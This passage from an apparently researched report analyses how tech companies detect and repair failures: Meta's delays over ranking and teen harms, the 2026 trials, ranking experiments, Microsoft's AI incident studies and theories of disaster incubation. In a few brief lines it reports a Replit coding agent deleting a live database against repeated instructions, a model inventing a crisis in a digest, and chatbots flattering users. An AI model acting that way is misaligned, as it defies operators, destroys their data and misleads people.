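Other fixes did appear to involve a tradeoff. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a proposal to stop boosting posts that the software expected people to reshare in long chains. Facebook made the change for political and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that it reduced false content. Staff wanted to extend it to other subjects. After a meeting with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, a manager told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions.

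This is unusually direct evidence of the incentive barrier. Staff had introduced the metric as a stand-in for users' well-being, and two years later a proposal to protect users had to avoid lowering it. Practitioners at other companies describe similar conflicts in interviews.

Facebook moved much faster in an emergency. It had given live video a weight of up to 600 to encourage people to stream, which helped some low-quality videos spread extremely quickly, according to an internal document. Immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the company capped the weight at 60. As with Waymo's restrictions, it could act quickly once the consequences of waiting were obvious to its own executives.

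Facebook's defenders make some fair points. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company has a team to find and limit the damage. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2021 that critics were using leaked documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company. He had also asked why it would run a large research programme if it wanted to ignore the results. The documents are a selection. Gizmodo, which published many of them, calls them "fragmented", and Merrill and Oremus acknowledge that executives sometimes heeded warnings. The quickest fixes are probably missing, as they are from recall filings and jailbreak records. The research programme does show that Facebook was looking for problems, which answers the charge of slow detection, but most of the delay over angry reactions came after detection.

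### Instagram and teenagers

Accounts of Instagram's effect on teenagers often combine several separate failure patterns, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The app recommended teenagers to adults who might abuse them, encouraged some teenagers to use it compulsively, and may have made some feel worse about their bodies.

The clearest case is Meta's recommendation of children's accounts to adults. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), quotes an internal document from June 2019. Meta's tests had found that people who followed children's accounts would be shown similar accounts, and that 26% of the users recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. That percentage would be more informative alongside the same figure for ordinary adults. In October 2020 an employee wrote in a chat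 that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80% of the adult–child connections that broke Meta's rules.

One obvious remedy was to make teenagers' accounts private by default. *Court Filings Allege Meta Downplayed Risks to Children and Misled the Public* (Alter, 2025, in TIME) describes a brief by plaintiffs suing Meta, who allege that its researchers recommended this change in 2019. They also allege that its growth team calculated the following year that the change would make Instagram lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. The brief quotes internal documents but comes from Meta's opponents. Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s in July 2021, about two years after the internal tests. It extended the default to all teenagers from September 2024, more than five years after the tests.

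Meta also knew that reducing compulsive use could reduce engagement. Witnesses in the New Mexico trial described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like". A May 2020 presentation contained a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. By August 2022, Meta's researchers estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app when most people would be asleep.

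Meta's early remedy was a prompt to take a break, which users had to switch on. PBS reported that very few teenagers did. In 2024, Meta made the prompt a default as part of Teen Accounts, a set of protections for users under 18, but teenagers could still swipe it away. According to Legal Newsline, Teen Accounts also left endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations in place.

The evidence on body image is weaker. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, The Wall Street Journal, 2021) quotes an internal finding from 2020 that 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that some of this research involved only 40 teenagers and could not establish causes. It added that on 11 of 12 problems in one survey, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped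 than that it hurt. The exception was body image. These are fair objections to treating the 32% as a measure of harm, but they don't explain why the company had not run a study that could measure it.

Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts because teenagers said the counts made them anxious, but its researchers found no improvement in overall well-being. The company still made hiding them an option in 2021, partly because executives expected the press and parents to approve.

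### Arturo Béjar's survey

From 2009 to 2015, Arturo Béjar led a Facebook engineering team responsible for protecting users. He returned from 2019 to 2021 as a consultant on well-being at Instagram, where he helped develop a survey that asked users what had happened to them on Instagram in the past seven days. In written testimony to the US Senate in November 2023, he said that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had reported unwanted sexual advances.

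Béjar emailed Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and other executives on 5 October 2021. He wrote that 51% of users had a bad or harmful experience within a week, 1% of those people reported it, and 2% of the reports led Instagram to remove anything. On those figures, 10,000 bad experiences would produce 100 reports and two removals, so a team that counted only reports or removals would miss almost all of them.

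Meta publishes a different measure, prevalence, which is the share of views going to content that breaks its rules. A comment can upset its target without breaking a rule, and a single unwanted message may badly affect one person while barely changing the total number of views. Meta correctly says that prevalence and surveys of users' perceptions measure different things. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for New Mexico, testified that the published reports assess Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common those problems are.

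Béjar proposed asking teenagers regularly about such experiences, publishing the answers, and giving users an easy way to report an unwanted advance. According to Béjar, Zuckerberg did not answer the email. Mosseri discussed the matter with Béjar, who saw no adequate change before leaving that autumn. This is one person's account of private conversations, but the email gives a firm date by which Meta's leaders had the survey results.

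### What the trials of 2026 decided

Meta's conduct towards young users came before several US courts in 2026.

| Case | Outcome | Finding on causes |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, consumer protection | 24 March: jury finds 75,000 violations and orders $375 million in penalties | Trial mainly concerned misleading statements |
| Los Angeles, one young woman | 25 March: jury finds Meta and Google negligent; damages total $6 million | Each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm |
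| New Mexico, public nuisance | 6 August: judge orders a $567 million fund and limits on teenagers' use | Meta contributed substantially to a youth mental health crisis |
| Oakland, claims by US states | 26 August: settlement of about $17 billion | None |

A Los Angeles jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days before finding Instagram and YouTube liable, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The case concerned one person, so it cannot show how common the harm is.

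In the New Mexico case, Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, analysed a 2023 survey of the state's students and estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with a mental health concern. The First Judicial District Court accepted these estimates and rejected the view of Meta's experts that studies had not definitively established causation. But Ward could adjust only for factors that the survey recorded. Some teenagers may use social media more because they are already unhappy, and a survey taken at one time cannot easily distinguish this from harm caused by social media. The estimates also cover all social media, so they do not isolate the effect of Instagram or its ranking.

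Even after finding Meta responsible, the judge did not order it to change its ranking. PPC Land reports that he called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational" and thought that orders about ranking would probably violate free-speech law and a statute protecting websites that host other people's content. He also did not restrict endless scrolling or autoplay. According to the ruling, quoted in Hendrix (2026), *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, changing features used across the industry could damage Meta competitively "to an unreasonable extent". For under-18s, the judge did order Meta to hide like counts by default, silence most notifications overnight and during school, and cap use at 90 hours a month. PBS reported that the order set no deadline for these changes and that Meta planned to appeal.

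The settlement with the states goes further on time limits, though Meta did not admit wrongdoing. Meta (2026) says that teenagers will have a two-hour daily limit across both apps and a block from midnight to 6 am, which they can lift only with a parent's permission. They will also be able to choose a non-personalised feed, but it will not be the default. Given how few teenagers switched on break prompts, most may never use it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some features are due within six months and others within a year. The first limits on time may therefore arrive more than eight years after the internal report on addictive-like features.

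Competition affects this remedy too. If YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour for each app and the night-time block will lengthen. Meta argues that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. This is plausible, and would make restrictions less useful and more expensive for whichever company acts first. It also gives each company a reason to wait for the others, but a court or legislature can remove that reason by imposing the same rule on all of them.

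The payments alone may not change Meta's calculation much. If Meta pays the full amount, which it puts at $18 billion, it will pay an average of $1.8 billion a year over ten years, or 0.9% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. About 30% of the total depends on YouTube and TikTok meeting certain conditions. The limits on use could cost the company more, because teenagers who spend less time on the apps see fewer advertisements.

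The settlement also ended the Oakland trial eight days after it began. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Béjar had testified and Mosseri had started to, but Zuckerberg was still expected to appear. A Kentucky school district's separate test case had settled in May, before trial (Reuters, *Meta settles first US case over school costs*, 2026). The public therefore lost two opportunities to hear executives questioned about why they had rejected particular fixes.

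### Experiments on ranking

Internal documents can show that Meta's staff believed ranking caused harm, but testing that belief requires giving similar people different feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each of 806 users in February 2023 with the newest posts from accounts that user followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the ranking chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose.

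This is good evidence that engagement ranking can show people more hostility than they want. It does not establish lasting effects, because participants rated posts immediately after seeing them.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for such effects in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, a collaboration between academics and Meta. For three months around the 2020 US election, they showed randomly chosen users the newest posts first and left others with the usual ranking. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The newest-first feed reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content on both apps. It had no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

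Users with the newest-first feed also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. This is a rare public estimate of how much usage Meta would lose by removing engagement ranking, and the loss is large enough to explain a good deal of reluctance. The change would also have been worse for users in one respect, because the newest-first feed showed them more untrustworthy content.

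The lack of an effect on polarisation is weaker evidence than it appears, because participants had already used ranked feeds for years and their friends went on using them. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta took emergency measures against misinformation during the study. The ranked feed in the comparison therefore contained less misinformation than usual for part of the time.

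*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests why switching ranking off might have little effect. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned almost 5,000 US users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from a chronological feed to a ranked one became more conservative on some issues, but people who moved the other way showed no comparable change. The ranking had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Neither switch significantly affected how people felt about the opposing party. If other effects of ranking persist in the same way, a late fix will leave some of the harm, and a test that only removes the ranking will underestimate its effects.

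A narrower change that keeps engagement ranking can still have measurable effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The study was short and used volunteers, but it tested a fix that a company could plausibly adopt.

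None of these experiments shows what ranking does to teenagers' mental health. In the closest large study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid adults to stay off one of the apps altogether for six weeks before the 2020 election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect was concentrated among women under 25, so the lack of younger teenagers in the study matters more.

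Meta had begun similar work. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, Reuters, 2025) describes a 2020 pilot in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. Its opponents say it suppressed the result, while Meta says the method was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was harmful might expect to feel better without it. Any study in which participants know they have given up an app has this weakness. An experiment that changed the ranking without telling users exactly how would have avoided much of it.

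### Did uncertainty about causes justify waiting?

Recommending children to adults suspected of abuse is itself a failure, whether or not anyone has established the causes of teenage depression. Meta had identified this failure in its own tests by June 2019 and only had to decide how much growth it would give up to prevent it.

Facebook had a somewhat better reason to hesitate over angry reactions. The 2019 finding was a correlation, and posts about real injustices also make people angry. But the company could change the weight given to these reactions for a small group of users, measure the result and change it back if the idea failed. When a fix is easy to make and reverse, a plausible warning is enough to justify a trial. The company only needed to prove that lowering the weight would improve what people saw, not that the weight was polarising society.

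The case for waiting is strongest for the broader claim that ranking damages teenagers' mental health. Experiments have found small average effects from leaving the apps, the New Mexico estimates depend on observational data, and a chronological feed would have its own problems. Removing ranking for everyone in 2019 on this evidence would have been unwise. But Meta should have tested the claim, because no other organisation could vary the ranking for millions of users, and it could not reasonably use the lack of evidence as a reason to carry on indefinitely.

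Meta could also have introduced milder protections while it gathered evidence, such as silencing overnight notifications. That change is easy to reverse, and losing sleep is harmful whether or not it leads to depression. Under the settlement, Meta will share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation. That should help outsiders study teenagers' well-being, but data on what people chose to do will have the same weakness as the New Mexico survey unless the foundation can also arrange randomised tests of the ranking.

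## What collections of incidents show about detection and repair times

Recall notices, post-mortems and Meta's internal documents mostly describe one failure at a time, and many became public because somebody had complained or sued. Several groups of researchers have studied many incidents together, which makes it possible to compare how long different kinds of failure take to find and fix. The best timing data come from Microsoft's own incident records. The other collections are small or rely on what companies and journalists chose to publish.

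### Microsoft's incident tickets

When one of Microsoft's cloud services goes wrong, a monitor or a person opens a ticket, and engineers record their work on it until the service recovers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers hundreds of thousands of tickets from the company's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, and the same number from its other services. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others.

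The difference arose partly because almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ones built for other software. Such monitors detect slow or failed requests more easily than bad answers, which users often had to report. Making the monitors more sensitive would have produced more false alarms, which already made up 11.0% of their alarms about generative AI, against 3.8% for other services. The data end in early 2024, so Microsoft's monitoring may have improved a good deal since.

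Engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor detected them than when a person reported them. A monitor's ticket names the failing service and often links to a troubleshooting guide, whereas a customer may only know that something is wrong. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the incidents reported by people to a different team, compared with about 9% of those detected by monitors. That gap is small, so misrouting probably explains only part of the difference in speed. Another likely reason is that engineers build monitors for faults they expect, which are easier to fix.

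Tickets that came with a guide closed sooner, but this may be partly because engineers can only write guides to problems they already understand. This is fairly encouraging for recurring failures, because by the third or fourth time a fault appears, somebody has usually dealt with it before and could have written down what worked.

On average, generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as the others. Chen and colleagues report averages of 1.12 and 0.65 "time units" because company policy kept them from publishing the real numbers. They count an incident as mitigated once engineers have relieved the symptoms. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of the severe incidents by changing the code, since it is quicker to roll back a release or improvise a workaround, which may leave the bug in place. The mitigation times are therefore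 closer to the time needed for an interim restriction than to the correction time, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the faults came back.

### Why minor incidents stay open longest

Low-severity incidents stayed open much longer than more serious ones, because engineers often left them unresolved. The most serious incidents, which may be harder to investigate, took longer than those of medium severity.

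Engineers rate each ticket by its own impact, so a recurring failure can look minor even after it has affected many people. Suppose an outage affects 10,000 people for one afternoon, while a small fault gives 100 different people a wrong answer every day. After 200 days the small fault has affected 20,000 people, but each new ticket about it still looks minor. Unless someone links the tickets and rates them as a whole, the fault can go unfixed indefinitely and affect more people.

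The real gap is probably wider than the measured one. Chen and colleagues excluded tickets that were still open when they collected the data, because those tickets didn't fully describe the cause and fix. Minor incidents stay open longest, so this must have excluded a disproportionate number of them, including the slowest.

### Separate clocks for detection, diagnosis and mitigation

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a later study also from Microsoft, was better designed to show how long each stage of an incident takes. It examined 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in the systems that run AI models for customers. Detection time ran from onset to detection, diagnosis time from detection to diagnosis, and mitigation time from onset to mitigation, which therefore includes the other two.

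However, Ranganathan and colleagues give durations for only one of these stages, mitigation. A quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April, and a quarter took more than about 49 hours in May. They attribute the rise to manual repairs, especially hotfixes, which are urgent changes to code or configuration that engineers must validate before release. That is plausible, but nobody outside Microsoft can check it without the matching detection and diagnosis times.

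Automatic checks caught 115 of the incidents (74%) before a customer reported them. The share in the earlier study was 62%, but the difference isn't good evidence that monitoring improved, because Ranganathan and colleagues counted only serious incidents, which are easier for a monitor to detect. They excluded less severe incidents to avoid "low signal events", but those had lasted longest in the earlier data. The most detailed scheme for timing the delay therefore hasn't yet been applied to the incidents where the delay is probably longest.

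Engineers only watched in 75 of the 156 cases, often because the fault cleared by itself. A typical mitigation time that includes these cases is a poor measure of how quickly the team repairs faults that need repair.

### Silent failures

Microsoft's tickets cover failures that somebody noticed and reported. Three studies from 2026 focus on silent failures or count them separately, and all three suggest that detection takes most of the time.

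*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examines 150 incidents in systems made of several AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that writes answers from them. Of these incidents, 97 came from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong outputs while passing all its health checks. Silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, while crashes took 12 minutes.

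In one of their cases, a scheduled job at a company changed the model that turned documents into numbers for searching, but not the one that did the same for users' questions. The search tool still returned the usual number of documents, but most were now irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later. No single component had failed, so the monitors on each component had nothing to detect.

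The average of 4.2 days is less reliable than it looks. Paul and Nandy give no median, so a few very long cases could account for much of it. They also included only incidents with a documented root cause, which excludes every failure that engineers never explained.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 19 of 36 public incidents as silent. The incidents come from sources such as court documents, regulators' files, company post-mortems and the press.

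| Kind of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers running out of memory | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration, such as out-of-date documents reaching the model | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced change in a supplier's model | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
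| Evaluation, where the tests themselves mislead | 5 | 5 | 30 days |

The order is believable, but the numbers are very small. The 36 incidents are not a random sample, and even if they were, the true share of silent failures could be anywhere from about 37% to 68%. Bajaj treats evaluation failures as silent by definition, and without them 14 of 31 incidents, or 45%, were silent. A second engineer labelled the kind of failure in 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj every time, but only Bajaj judged which failures were silent. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved faulty accounting software rather than AI.

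Bajaj's detection times also mix the time taken to catch a single error with the time taken to recognise a recurring failure. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief containing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The time until somebody caught them measures how well people checked that brief, not how long OpenAI took to recognise that ChatGPT invents cases.

### One system followed for eight weeks

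Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a single system much more closely, a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising news, and sent the results to its owner. Wu wrote a full post-mortem of each of the 22 silent failures that the team closed between 9 April and 2 June 2026. The failures had lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

A person found about 70% of the incidents by reading the output and thinking something looked wrong. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing through most of the incidents. That result partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents, since the collection includes only failures that had gone through a period when every indicator looked normal. The share that a person found is more informative, but Wu was an unusually attentive user who set aside half an hour a week to read the output critically. Someone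 who skimmed it would have found fewer faults and found them later.

Errors are harder to spot in the output when a language model hides them. In one incident, a garbled character caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up in the assistant's notes. The model that summarised the notes then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant delivered as a routine digest. There was no such crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

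Wu estimates that detecting silent failures took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them. The longest case fits this estimate less well than the others because much of the delay was spent on diagnosis. A backup to an external disk failed for 60 days, and Wu spent several weeks of that time testing six wrong explanations. The diagnostic tools lacked permission to read the disk and returned nothing, which the team recorded as normal.

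The study also has some of the only systematic evidence on whether failures recur after a fix. Wu's team repaired a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake in eight other places. Every recurrence followed a fix that had dealt with a single instance. Wu recorded no recurrences where the team had also written a check that searched all the code for the same kind of mistake. However, the follow-up lasted only weeks, and Wu and Claude classified the failures of a system they ran themselves.

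### The failures that are missing

All these collections make detection look faster than it is. A failure can enter them only after somebody has found it, so those that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing. For example, a system might develop two new silent faults every day for 90 days, one that takes 10 days to notice and one that takes 80. By the ninetieth day, its operators would have found 80 of the first kind and only 10 of the second. The faults they knew about would have taken about 18 days to notice on average, although the true average is 45.

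Wu's system was about three months old when the study ended, so no failure in it could have lasted longer than that. The 60-day backup fault had been present for about two thirds of the system's life. A study of such a young system cannot show whether an older one would contain faults that had gone unnoticed for a year. Wu acknowledges this and argues that it strengthens the case for taking silent failures seriously. Wu is right that the study would understate how long failures can last, but the argument doesn't show by how much.

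Open tickets cause a milder version of the problem, which Microsoft could largely solve by keeping them in the data as unfinished intervals, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy did with software flaws. This method doesn't work for faults that nobody has noticed.

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, suggest that the bias also affects which faults engineers repair. They work at Metriqual and study gateways, the software that passes requests between an application and several AI providers. In one fault they found, two processes updated the same conversation at once and the second overwrote the first, so parts of the conversation were lost even though every request appeared to succeed. Pandey and Singh argue that loud failures get fixed because monitors catch them, while silent ones accumulate. This explanation is plausible, but they catalogue only five failures, two of them silent, so they cannot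 show how often this happens.

Researchers can avoid the problem by planting faults themselves, because they then know when each one began and how many there are. Paul and Nandy planted 23 kinds of fault in a test system, 100 times each. The system recovered in 29 minutes on average with basic monitoring, and in 8 minutes with three or more of their recommended protections. These times are far shorter than the 32 to 49 hours in Microsoft's records, but we can probably learn little from them about live systems, because a planted fault is one that somebody has already thought of. Wu reviewed 15 of the real incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them. In 12 cases, nobody had considered the relevant aspect of the system.

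### Outages and harmful behaviour

Microsoft's figures mainly describe services that became slow or stopped working. In the earlier study, only 14.5% of the severe incidents involved bad output, and 3.8% involved a malfunction in the filters that block harmful content. In the later study, about five of the 156 incidents produced invalid output, whereas 115 involved the standard code for an internal server error.

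An outage is easier to correct than a flaw in a chatbot's behavior because people agree on what a working service looks like. Engineers can restart a server and see within minutes whether requests succeed. Almost a fifth of the severe generative AI incidents in the earlier study cleared up without intervention. A chatbot that flatters users or gives worse advice to one group is unlikely to improve on its own, and before fixing it, the developer has to decide what a good answer would be and how to test for it. When OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, for example, the model's older tendency to flatter remained.

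The hours in Microsoft's records are therefore best read as showing how quickly a well-staffed team works when everybody agrees that something is broken. Bajaj's much smaller sample supports this reading, with a median detection time of two hours for infrastructure problems and three days for safety and compliance problems. No study has yet measured repair times for a large number of harmful behaviours.

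### What public databases can say about recurrence and repair

Two public collections seem able to fill this gap. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news stories automatically and is updated almost continuously.

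Neither permits a sound estimate of how often failures recur. The AI Incident Database has about four reports per incident, but these are often several articles about one event, so the number of reports reflects press interest. Its "variants", which mark repeats of a known incident, are a better measure of recurrence. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would link new reports to existing incidents, which could make repeats easier to find. Even then, a count of variants would give only a minimum, because journalists have less reason to cover the tenth case of a familiar fault than the first. The failures that recur most may therefore have the most missing cases.

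*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Sean McGregor of the organisation that runs the database, notes that databases built from news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when a US user sought support. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries described many people at once, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the twelve entries represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, compared with two the year before, so a single company announcement can evidently change such a count more than any change in the chatbots.

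Incident counts must also be compared with how much a product is used to show whether a failure is becoming more or less common. If reports of a fault double from 20 to 40 a month while use of the product triples, reports per use have fallen by a third. After a repair, complaints may fall because the fix worked or because people stopped using the feature. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, observe that companies rarely publish the number of miles, hours or requests involved. They conclude that incident reports without these figures are useful for sorting causes but not for calculating rates.

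Repair times are even harder to determine. The OECD monitor can record the actions taken in response to an incident, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes. But most engineering fixes and retraining appear only in companies' unpublished records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly notes that outsiders cannot examine internal incident databases. A public entry may show that a company apologised or suspended a product in a given week, but this does not establish when the fault was corrected or whether it stayed corrected.

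A more specialised collection has the same gaps. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records about AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email or a command line. It merges all reports of one event into a single record, and does the same for a whole campaign of attacks. This prevents double counting but also removes repeats that would help measure recurrence. For 390 of the records, the sources contain no information on whether safeguards worked. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, state that their counts cannot be used to calculate failure rates.

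Their data do show how few early warnings become public when no attacker is involved. Of the 92 failures without an attacker, 87 had caused actual harm. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after people had repeatedly told it not to make changes. Near misses are probably much more common than five in 92, but the news seldom covers them. Researchers looking for the first sign of a failure pattern in public records will therefore usually find the first reported harm instead.

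The databases can provide a lower limit on how long a particular failure lasted. A researcher can choose one narrowly defined pattern, collect every dated instance and measure the time from the first to the last. The failure persisted, or kept returning, for at least that long. The last instance does not date the repair, because journalists may have lost interest. Comparing many patterns would also require consistent definitions. Sidhu and colleagues describe such analysis across incidents as still at an early stage, without the common categories and reporting system it needs.

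## Why people and organisations discount warnings

Incident records often show that somebody saw a failure and left it alone, but they seldom show why. The Microsoft engineers who left minor tickets open may have been too busy to deal with them, or may have stopped seeing the faults as a problem. Barry Turner and Diane Vaughan, sociologists who studied disasters, developed influential explanations of such behaviour. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University later tested a related idea in experiments. Most of the evidence on people who build AI is self-reported.

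### Turner's incubation period

*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared the public inquiries into three disasters, including the collapse of a coal tip onto a school in Aberfan, Wales, in 1966. Turner extended the work to 11 years of British inquiries in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, which coined the term "disaster incubation", according to the essay *Disaster Incubation*.

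Turner's sequence begins with an organisation whose precautions seem adequate to the people in charge. During the incubation period, people overlook or misread a growing number of events that contradict their beliefs about the hazard. A precipitating event, such as a landslide or a fire, then exposes the danger. Harm and rescue follow, and afterwards people revise their beliefs and rules.

Three of the causes he identified are rigid beliefs within an institution, neglect of complaints from outsiders, and decoys. A decoy is a more noticeable problem that distracts people from the real hazard, so when they deal with the decoy, they think they have dealt with the danger. Waymo's November update could have had this effect, because it corrected one cause of the school-bus violations while others remained.

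Turner's later work with Nick Pidgeon also considers who is surprised by a disaster. UNESP's *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of teaching slides on their 1997 book, stresses that knowledge of risks and precautions is unevenly distributed in society. An organisation can therefore be in its incubation period while outsiders know about the danger. In Austin, for example, the school district had bus-camera footage of violations that continued after Waymo considered its remedy complete.

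### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had objected to launching in the cold. Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers broke no rules and did not think they were gambling with lives. According to Psych Safety, which publishes summaries of safety research, the usual explanation is that the managers knowingly overrode the engineers because of schedule and budget pressure.

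Vaughan's explanation is a cycle that NASA repeated for years. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as more O-ring erosion than they had expected. NASA formally acknowledged the problem, the engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it returned safely, the damage NASA had just accepted became the standard for judging the next anomaly. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. Nobody had to approve the whole change from the cautious standard of 1977 to the risky one of 1986, because each decision departed only slightly from the one before.

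According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA engineers repeatedly tried to fix the fault, including by using a heat-resistant putty as an additional sealant, and the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. But the shuttle had also returned safely before the fixes, so a safe return was poor evidence that they worked. By the time engineers warned about the cold, they did not have enough data to persuade managers that the launch was unsafe. After years of accepting damage, NASA in effect required strong evidence to stop a launch.

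Whether Vaughan is right affects which remedies would work. Penalties may deter managers who knowingly gamble, but they are less likely to deter people who sincerely believe a risk is acceptable. Insiders can come to see as normal what outsiders would call "objectively deviant", as Vaughan put it in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. Facebook's delay over angry reactions looks more like a knowing trade-off, since staff still regarded the effects as harmful.

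### The problem of starting from disasters

Turner and Vaughan started with disasters and worked backwards, so they could not tell how often people ignore similar warnings without harm. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 organisations have a disaster, and that nine of those ten had ignored complaints from outsiders. If half of the other 990 also ignored complaints, then 504 organisations did so, and only nine of them, or 1.8%, had a disaster. Almost every disaster would have followed ignored complaints, but the organisations that ignored them would have a risk only 0.8 percentage points above the 1% average.

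The start of an incubation period is also somewhat arbitrary. An investigator can nearly always find an earlier decision that contributed to a disaster, and neither theory has a rule for when to stop looking.

Vaughan's evidence is less vulnerable to hindsight than most because she used documents that NASA's staff wrote before the accident, which show how people justified each launch at the time. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 was also a partial test of the theory she had published seven years earlier. Foam had repeatedly struck shuttles during launch without destroying one, and NASA had come to accept the strikes. But Columbia was another known disaster, so it cannot show how many organisations accept repeated anomalies and turn out to be right.

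### Experiments on near misses

In an experiment, researchers can control who hears about a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck had prevented failure. The participants included students and NASA employees and contractors. They rated the manager similarly for the near miss and the success, but significantly differently for the failure. They therefore seemed to judge the manager more by the outcome than by the quality of the decisions.

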